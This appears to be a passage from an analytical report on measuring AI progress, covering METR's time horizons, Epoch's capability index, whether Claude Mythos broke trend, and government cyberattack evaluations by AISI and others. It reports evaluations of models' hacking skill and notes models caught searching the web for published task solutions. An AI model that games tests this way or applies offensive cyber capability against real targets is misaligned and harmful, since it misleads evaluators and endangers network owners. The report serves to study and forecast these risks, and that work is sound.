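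The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower, or 3.7 doublings, which is about 16 months of progress at the 131-day pace. The result is therefore compatible with either a dramatic acceleration or none. Lee quotes David Rein, a METR researcher, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Rein's colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

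Mythos went further beyond the range. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, follows METR's rule of leaving models above that limit out of the fitted trend. This is sensible, but it means the fitted line can't show whether Mythos broke the trend. In the spring of 2026, when central bankers most wanted to know how unusual the model was, the best-known chart gave only a lower limit with a wide margin of error. METR didn't publish that estimate until 8 May, about a month after Anthropic announced the model.

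Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take weeks away from their jobs. Even in Time Horizon 1.1, METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

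*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's newest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

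Lee assumed a doubling every six or seven months and so expected week-long tasks in 2027, but they arrived earlier. The new doubling time of 3.6 months is also somewhat shorter than the 4.3 months (131 days) in Time Horizon 1.1. But the earlier revision changed the slope just by changing the tasks, so this difference is too small to show a further acceleration.

### The human times

Witkin argues that people can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart, mainly because of how METR obtained the human times. For the HCAST tasks, METR had 286 successful human attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task. It recruited the engineers who attempted them mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin considers this sample far too small and biased to represent software engineers, let alone people in general.

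Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. But the payment scheme rewarded speed too. An engineer who completed a task received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people took, and whoever finished fastest received a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that time. At $75 an hour, on a task that takes four hours on average, taking an extra hour would earn an engineer $75 but risk losing a $300 bonus. It is hard to say whether people worked slower or faster than they would have in an ordinary job.

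METR itself believes its human times are probably too long, for a different reason. Its engineers lack the background knowledge of someone who works on the project every day. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. According to Naam, an expert in the particular field could be as much as ten times faster.

These errors affect the level of the line much more than its slope. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The corrected line would reach any given level one doubling later, or about four months at the 131-day pace. Even a tenfold error would add only about 14 months. The objection therefore weakens the claim that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do an employee's working day much more than it weakens the claim that growth has been exponential.

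The slope would be wrong if the error grew or shrank with task length, which is a real possibility for the longest tasks because most of their times are estimates. Using only successful attempts could also make hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who struggled most may never have finished.

Witkin's objection about memorisation could affect the slope too. About a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have solutions on the public internet, so models may have seen them in training. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in METR's first version, and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. If newer models have memorised more of these than older ones had, the line is too steep. METR's January revision doesn't rule this out, because all the tasks it added also came from HCAST.

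### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR and its critics agree that its tasks are tidier than most real work. The original paper lists several differences: a computer can score every task, no task involves other people or AI systems, few involve scarce resources, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment rarely changes unless the model acts on it. METR turned such differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored its longer tasks on them. As of March 2025, no model had succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

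METR answered that the trend looked fairly similar at different levels of messiness, even though AI scored lower on the messier tasks. But this compared tidy tasks with slightly less tidy ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and that none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

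METR's later research supports its critics' doubts about how long the horizons are, but also supports METR's finding that they grow exponentially. A model scored substantially lower when people judged its work as a whole than when automatic tests did. In other domains, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of a day for one kind of work and a few minutes for another.

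The gap between tidy and messy work may also widen, because companies increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which are also the tasks METR can score. *How to game the METR plot* observes that the first version had just 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models of 2025. Most were hacking exercises or machine-learning problems, and OpenAI has publicly said it trains its coding models on both kinds of task. Such training can inflate METR's results even if companies aren't aiming at its chart.

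Lee expects the problem to get worse as tasks grow longer. In work that lasts weeks or months, people's goals change, tasks depend on one another, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Managers find it hard to judge how well people do such work, so a reliable test for AI will be hard to build. The abilities researchers can measure may then differ more and more from the ones people care about.

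The November 2026 update has some direct evidence on this. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist cited by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results show that a large gap remains, but a score of zero doesn't show how quickly it is closing. Data from real work point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed only 46% of internal research tasks lasting two to four hours, a comparison that a later section examines.

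If messiness shortens the horizon by a constant factor, progress on real work follows the same exponential with a delay. If it shortens long horizons by a larger factor than short ones, progress on real work is slower than METR's line. METR's results in other domains fit a constant delay better, but they mostly cover tasks that a computer can score.

### Success half the time

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written a few days after METR published its estimate for Mythos, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. At 80%, the horizons are much shorter. Opus 4.5 originally had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes the 80% horizon as about the same as that of older models. The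 record 50% horizon came entirely from the longer tasks.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates over the years, and it expects the same of higher success rates. It doesn't report a 99% horizon, and its expectation about 99% remains an assumption. Measuring that horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 80% horizon caught up after Opus 4.5. For Mythos it was about 4 hours, according to Naam, although METR was using a different set of tasks by then.

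Marcus also points out that only Mythos's 50% horizon was beyond the range of METR's tasks. Its 80% horizon of 4 hours was well within that range, so anyone who wanted to know whether Mythos was on trend could have checked that first.

Marcus warns more broadly that exponential growth ends. A baby that doubles its weight in four months doesn't go on to weigh a trillion pounds, and shortages of energy or chips could slow AI down. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also considered a logistic curve, which levels off, but rejected it because growth showed no sign of slowing. METR acknowledges, though, that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, and that tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. So the fit can't be used to predict when the growth will end, and Marcus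 doesn't give a date either.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* put recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. A doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared as of November 2026.

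### What a longer horizon means for danger

METR built the time horizon metric partly to help anticipate dangerous capabilities. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the aim as better predictors of capabilities that could lead to people losing control of AI. A model that can complete long software tasks alone needs less supervision to be useful, but it could also do more harm before anyone intervened. The tasks include hacking exercises and AI research problems, so the time horizon measures dangerous capabilities more directly than a test of general knowledge would.

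The time horizon is still an average and can hide a change in hacking ability alone, so AISI and others calculate separate time horizons for cyber tasks. The metric does not measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Even for hacking, METR's tasks leave out much of what makes an attack difficult. People monitor a defended company network, the network changes during the attack, and one careless step can get the intruder thrown out. METR says its tasks mostly lack these conditions, so a model's horizon could overstate what it can do against a real target. But Marcus's complaint about reliability matters less here, because an attacker with many targets can do damage at success rates well below 50%.

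METR has tried a measure for AI research that doesn't depend on passing or failing. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget, and the human is above it. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, although by the ordinary time horizon it could already complete software tasks lasting more than three hours. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1.5%.

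METR gives models tasks and checks whether they complete them, so both measures cover only ability, not what a model or its user would try to do. Two models with a 40-hour horizon could pose very different risks if one refused to help with an attack.

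## Composite indices of general capability

Combining existing benchmarks is cheaper than timing people on ever longer tasks, as METR does. When models saturate one test, harder ones can still measure progress. The best-known composite index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Composite indices are difficult to build because different models take different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the index using 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores available. A plain average of the available scores would be misleading, because a strong model that took only hard tests could average less than a weak model that took only easy ones.

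### Joining tests that different models took

The solution comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues assume that one formula governs every score:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the ability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b on the same scale. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes that point.

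Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. Model B takes both tests. Its 88% on the easy test puts it two units above A, and its 12% on the hard test puts it two units below that test's difficulty. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its ability equals the hard test's difficulty. This puts C four units above A, although they have no test in common.

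Real scores are noisy and nobody knows the slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. The calculation uses no release dates or data on computing power, so the best models need not form a straight line over time, but Ho and colleagues found that they roughly did. The estimated abilities also accounted for 85% of the variation between models in METR's time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

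The size of a point is arbitrary, because Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also recalculates all the scores when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in the September 2026 data. Differences of about a point between editions therefore mean little.

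### Steady progress on a curved scale

The same formula explains why a single benchmark can misrepresent the pace of progress. If a test has a slope of 1, and each model in a series is one unit more able than the last, starting three units below the test's difficulty, the first eight models score 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gain from one model to the next grows from 7 points to 23 and then shrinks to 3. These scores would suggest slow progress, then a breakthrough, then a plateau, although ability rose by the same amount every time.

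"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" described progress as slow in 2021, when scores were at the bottom of such a curve. A forecaster who has only the low scores can't tell how steep the curve will become.

Benchmarks vary a lot in steepness. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two of equal difficulty, WeirdML (a programming test) and ARC-AGI (a set of puzzles). The last row of the table converts the difference into time, assuming the best models gain 14 points a year, the recent pace.

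| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Time needed at 14 points a year | about 2½ years | about 11 months |

The same models would seem to improve gradually on one test and master the other within a year. This extends Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about scoring to whole benchmarks, and it is no more reassuring here if the test with the steep rise is the one that matches a dangerous capability.

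### One line or two

Epoch AI fit two lines to the models that led the index when they came out, using data from 1 September 2026. The non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, gained about 6 points a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, began with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, and the best of them have gained 14 points a year. Their line also starts almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line at that point. Extending the non-reasoning line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, while Claude Fable 5, which came out that month, scored 162.5.

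Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a backtest to examine whether two lines are the right description. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the data before a cutoff and checked their predictions for later models, repeating this with successively later cutoffs. It ran the test on the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML. On the first three, a single straight line did worse than curves that allowed for acceleration, and the best choice overall was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Several upward-bending curves did about as well on individual metrics, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The choice of curve affects forecasts, because two straight lines imply a constant pace until something changes again, while a bending curve implies that progress keeps getting faster.

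The backtest also gives the two-line description the benefit of hindsight, because it sorts models into reasoning and non-reasoning after that distinction turned out to matter. A forecaster in September 2024 would have had to decide that two new OpenAI models needed a separate trend line.

With today's scores, someone could have noticed a jump above the older trend line within about three months of September 2024, and the steeper slope within a year. That September, the top of Epoch's 90% range for the next model on the older line was 137.7, and o1-mini scored 136.6, inside the range. In December the top was 139.2 and o1 scored 142.7, clearly outside it. That score could still have been a single step up, with the old pace resuming afterwards. In that case, the frontier would have been at about 147 by August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 150.

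But nobody had this chart in 2024. When Epoch announced that the index's growth had sped up by 90%, it dated the change to April 2024 using data that included Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, ironically, the faster trend apparently began when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

April 2024 is also five months before the first reasoning models. This gap probably exists because the method fits a continuous line with a bend. If scores jump, such a line has to bend upward before the jump to reach the higher scores.

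Ho and colleagues tested how well their method would detect such a change as it happened. In simulated data where the pace suddenly doubled for all models, they usually detected the change within two or three months. But in simulations with no change, the method raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. If an analyst thought there was a 20% chance that the pace had doubled, and the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm should raise that probability only to about 40%. In the real data, the largest acceleration in the history of the index was 1.95 times, which would not have raised an alarm because it fell just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold.

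By their calculation, someone who extended the trend in September 2024 would have forecast slightly too low over the following year. They chose that date as the worst possible one because reasoning models were just arriving. The error is smaller than the 19-point gap in June 2026, partly because it covers only a year and partly because errors in slope grow over time.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic objection. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the distance between scores also depends on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not represent the same progress as one from 150 to 160. The essay adds that people build benchmarks with current models in mind, so the acceleration in both the ECI and METR's chart may be a shared artefact.

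The first point is right. Whether progress is "twice as fast" depends on the scale, while whether GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 does not. Epoch's results give some support to the second point. The three metrics that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning. WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch warns that the speed-up may be less general than its headline numbers suggest. The two charts agree closely on pace. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's figure for models since 2023. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between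 two unrelated kinds of test would be.

The second line has held since then. Its last data point was Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out in July about two points below it, and then GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to a September entry in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The line gives 165.8 for that week. For early December it gives 168.8, with a 90% range from 165.2 to 175.0. That range covers almost ten points, or about eight months of progress at the current pace, so a model can score well above the central estimate and still count as on trend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top by mid-November, but Epoch had changed its statistical method by then, which complicates any comparison with the September line.

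### Did Mythos break the trend?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used its own version of the index to assess whether progress had accelerated. A summary called *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes that version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones, so the results aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Most of the tests were also too easy for Mythos, which made its score less certain.

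On Anthropic's chart, earlier Claude models formed a clear straight line and Mythos was well above it. Anthropic later put the distance at 5.8 points. The line rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead of it. To measure acceleration, Anthropic divided the slope after a chosen model by the slope before it. The ratio was 1.86 if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it came at Opus 4.6. The higher ratio depends on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the ratio would have been roughly half as large.

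Naam converted the Mythos score to Epoch's public scale and agreed that it departed from the trend line for Anthropic's models. But Mythos was only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, so Naam concluded that Anthropic had caught up and that AI as a whole had not accelerated. Greenblatt questioned this analysis, and Mowshowitz answered it in the thezvi post by comparing Claude models only with each other.

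Epoch's data contain no score for Mythos Preview, so Naam's conversion is hard to check directly. They include Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released two months later and which shows the same pattern. The table compares recent Claude models with Epoch's line for the best reasoning models from any company, and with a straight line through the six models that were Anthropic's best at release, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.6 a year later. The Anthropic line rises 13.6 points a year on the public index too.

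| Model | Release | ECI | Distance from industry line | Distance from Claude line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | −4.3 | −0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | −3.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | −3.8 | +0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 | +4.8 |

Fable 5 was four months ahead of the trend for Anthropic's models and almost exactly on the trend for the best model from any company. The Anthropic trend is better for predicting Anthropic's next model, but the industry trend is the relevant one for a central bank that wants to know when any company will have a model of a given ability. Naam's reading is therefore the better answer to the broader question about predictability, which is that general capability on this index was not surprising in the spring of 2026.

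Mowshowitz's objection is still a good one. He argues that Mythos probably shares the weaknesses that had always lowered Claude's scores. If so, a Claude model that matches OpenAI's on the index must be ahead on the things Claude does well. Ho and colleagues support his premise with evidence that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data, which attributed most of the variation in scores to general ability and a second factor. Its author named this factor "Claudiness", meaning good at code but poor at vision and mathematics. Skill with code is much more relevant to hacking than skill with images, so models with equal scores could differ in ways that matter for security.

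Mowshowitz attributes the jump to model size, since Mythos is larger than the Opus models and a larger model should do better than the trend for smaller ones. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos was in line with expectations given its size and the elapsed time, but that the renewed ability to build bigger models was itself a break from the trend. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, fits this account because it was only 1.0 point above the old line on Anthropic's chart. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said that AI assistance had not been significant, though it kept the details private.

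The choice of index and comparison group still matters because, according to Globaia, METR's November 2026 estimate of faster progress inside Anthropic relies on Anthropic's version of the index.

### What an average hides

A single score can rank the wrong model first for a particular purpose. GPT-6 Astra led the general index in September with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch also calculates indices for separate fields on the same scale. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone worried about AI-written exploits who looked only at the general index would have focused on the model with the lower software engineering score.

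*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* (2026) divides the score further, into scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities (completing tasks with many steps), fluid intelligence and older question-answering tests. Its results suggest that by the summer of 2026 models had passed every group of human experts on scientific knowledge, but were only reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic work and were still behind human experts on fluid intelligence. Some runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently, which moved the dates by months or years. An overall score doesn't show these differences between abilities, which matter for biological weapons because scientific knowledge and the ability to carry out a long project are both important there.

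The formula also understates sudden gains in a single skill, because each model has only one ability score, fitted to dozens of benchmarks. If a model jumps from 20% to 80% on one test but does not improve on the others, its ECI barely moves, and most of the gain is treated as error in the fit. Conversely, Marcus, quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that Mythos was no better at biology than the previous model, although its general score had jumped. Epoch acknowledges that highly specialised models may receive low scores even if they are very capable in their field, so a modest model trained specifically for hacking or virology would not stand out on the chart.

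The general index omits many of the benchmarks relevant to hacking. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate cyber index, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend.

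## Cyberattack skill: tests by government and independent researchers

AISI has measured AI models' hacking skill directly since 2023. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, reports that the success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. It adds that 2025 was the first year any model completed an expert-level task, one requiring up to ten years of experience. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

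These scores clearly show that AI models are getting better at cyberattacks, but it is unclear how big an improvement each step up in difficulty represents, so AISI also calculates time horizons.

### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI's method resembles METR's but uses hacking exercises instead of general software tasks. In each exercise, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%.

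AISI limits each model to reading and writing 2.5 million tokens of text per task. With this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI acknowledges that the limit is low and understates what models can do, particularly recent ones, which benefit most from extra tokens. It keeps the limit so that it can compare old and new models. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

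In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which the government published that December. AISI's internal estimate in February 2026 was 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, equivalent to 5.9-fold growth a year. AISI described this estimate in a post, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) covered in mid-May. By then, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded even the faster trend. A bank or ministry that followed AISI's published figures was probably still using the 8-month estimate when Anthropic announced Mythos.

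If the trend line passed through Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes, the best model's horizon in April 2026 would have been about 28 minutes with a doubling time of 8 months, or about 40 minutes with a doubling time of 4.7 months. Mythos Preview instead solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts between 8 and 12 hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token cap.

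Six tasks are too few to measure the new horizon. A model that could solve only 80% of tasks of that length would still have about a one-in-four chance of solving all six (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). AISI also has few human completion times for these six. It can therefore tell that both models were far above the line, but not how far. METR had the same difficulty with Mythos.

The earlier part of the trend is more robust. When AISI left out any one model, the doubling time before Mythos stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated an 80% doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results for the same period. Leaving out models doesn't test the effect of task choice, though, and METR's own revision showed that new tasks can change a slope considerably. In May, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated departure from the trend or the start of a faster one.

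### Estimates from outside government

Sean Peters, a software engineer, had already applied METR's method to hacking in mid-2025, as a self-funded hobby project. Peters combined five collections totaling 552 tasks. The shortest were command-line exercises that take an expert a second or so, and the longest was a competition problem that took the first successful team 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months.

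Peters acknowledged that most of the human times were estimates made with AI help, that each model had only one attempt per task, and that the models had almost certainly seen many of the tasks in training. Several times, Peters caught models searching the web for published solutions. The rankings were also noisy, with OpenAI's small o4-mini finishing slightly ahead of its larger o3.

The five-month figure is close to AISI's later 4.7 months, but partly by luck. Peters (2025) announced a more careful version with Jack Payne that November, and the work led to Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia. Peters says that Lyptus based its study on tests with ten professional security practitioners. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.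 Peters's original trend line also started in 2019, so the more careful study found growth about half as fast over much the same period.

| Estimate | Models included | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | since 2019 | 50% | about 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
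| Lyptus, 2026 | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

The two recent estimates that start in 2024 are reasonably close, although AISI and Lyptus used different tasks, experts and success rates. The horizons themselves are much harder to compare than their growth rates. Lyptus found that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, had 50% horizons of roughly three hours, about 30 times what Peters had measured about eight months earlier. Peters's methods are a more likely explanation for this gap than a doubling every seven weeks. Peters's models had to stop after 15 or 25 actions, and Peters compared them with elite competition teams, whose times are very short. Extending Peters's trend line from its 6-minute starting point would have predicted a horizon of under 20 minutes.

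The token budget alone can have a similar effect, so a horizon means little without it. Lyptus first gave each model two million tokens per task, then let GPT-5.3 Codex retry the tasks it had failed with ten million. Its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. At a doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens, since Lyptus re-ran only the failures.

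The budgets on these trend lines are also less than most serious attackers would spend. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each task in its suite, a fixed limit that keeps the trend comparable over time. In AISI's latest test (described below), a typical successful attack used 73 million tokens and cost $168. At that average price, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

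Epoch AI's cyber index gives a numerical estimate of how far ahead of the trend a model was, which AISI's suite could not. Measured against a line through the scores of leading models since early 2025, Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were almost certainly ahead of the trend, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain.

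People who tested Mythos in the spring disagreed about it partly because they were testing different versions. An early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through development) was very close to GPT-5.5 in skill, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Scores on several popular tests were also near the maximum, so those tests couldn't separate Mythos from GPT-5.5. The gap became clear on newer, harder tests, including ExploitBench, which has 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws in several programs.

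Researchers released those tests after the first comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The 7-month figure therefore measures how unusual the model looks in retrospect, not how badly someone's forecast failed. Epoch still described ExploitBench, one of the new tests, as unsaturated in June, but Mathrubhumi English reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it in September.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI attributes hacking skill increasingly to general improvements in programming and autonomy, rather than to training aimed at attacks. If so, the trend in general capability should give some warning of hacking ability, but it might not predict how strong that ability will be. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead on hacking, while Claude Fable 5, from the same generation, was almost exactly on the industry's general trend.

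### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index test whether a model can exploit a flaw, not whether it can find one. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, for example, give the model a description of the flaw. The evidence of a jump in exploitation skill in 2026 is strong, because many models have taken the same tests and a computer can check whether the exploit works. The jump also appeared in Anthropic's own trials on real software, where earlier models could rarely turn a flaw into full control over what a program does and Mythos Preview often could.

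When Epoch reviewed the evidence in June, it found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, so researchers had to rely on counts of reported vulnerabilities. Epoch tracked 21 notable organisations, including companies with early access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software. The number of severe flaws reported by the 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

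A count like this reflects effort as well as skill. Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their code, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. A weaker model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security startup AISLE says that some small models, which anyone can download, recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. This suggests that the surge came partly from more searching, though it doesn't prove that the small models could have replaced Mythos, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

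Results from curl, a widely used library for transferring data, support the same conclusion. Its maintainers had already examined the code with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Epoch interprets this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. But curl is only one codebase, and it had been audited so heavily that even a much better tool would have had little left to find.

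Companies whose code had been searched less thoroughly were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as elite security researchers, but said it found no entirely new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch concludes that the improvement in discovery probably consisted mostly of fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are severe, both of which save time for the people who check the reports.

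Later tests measure discovery more directly, with mixed results. The consultancy Booz Allen gave nine frontier models a real, previously unseen flaw in a large production library. All nine scored zero, although they did almost perfectly on flaws that testers had planted. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* calls this the clearest limit on what the models could do. The result is a reason not to infer too much from planted flaws, but a single hard problem can't measure how often models succeed in general.

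The security company Irregular used a wider range of problems. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI released these models about two months apart. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard problems than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard than on medium, so the labels don't match difficulty for AI very well. But Astra did better than Sol at all three lower levels, and both models had the same targets, so having more code to search can't explain the difference. This is better evidence of a jump in discovery than anything available for Mythos Preview in the spring.

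### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

Finding and exploiting one flaw is usually only part of an attack. AISI tests whole attacks on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model must complete many steps in sequence. The first, "The Last Ones", represents a small company with weak defences. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and nobody is watching for intruders.

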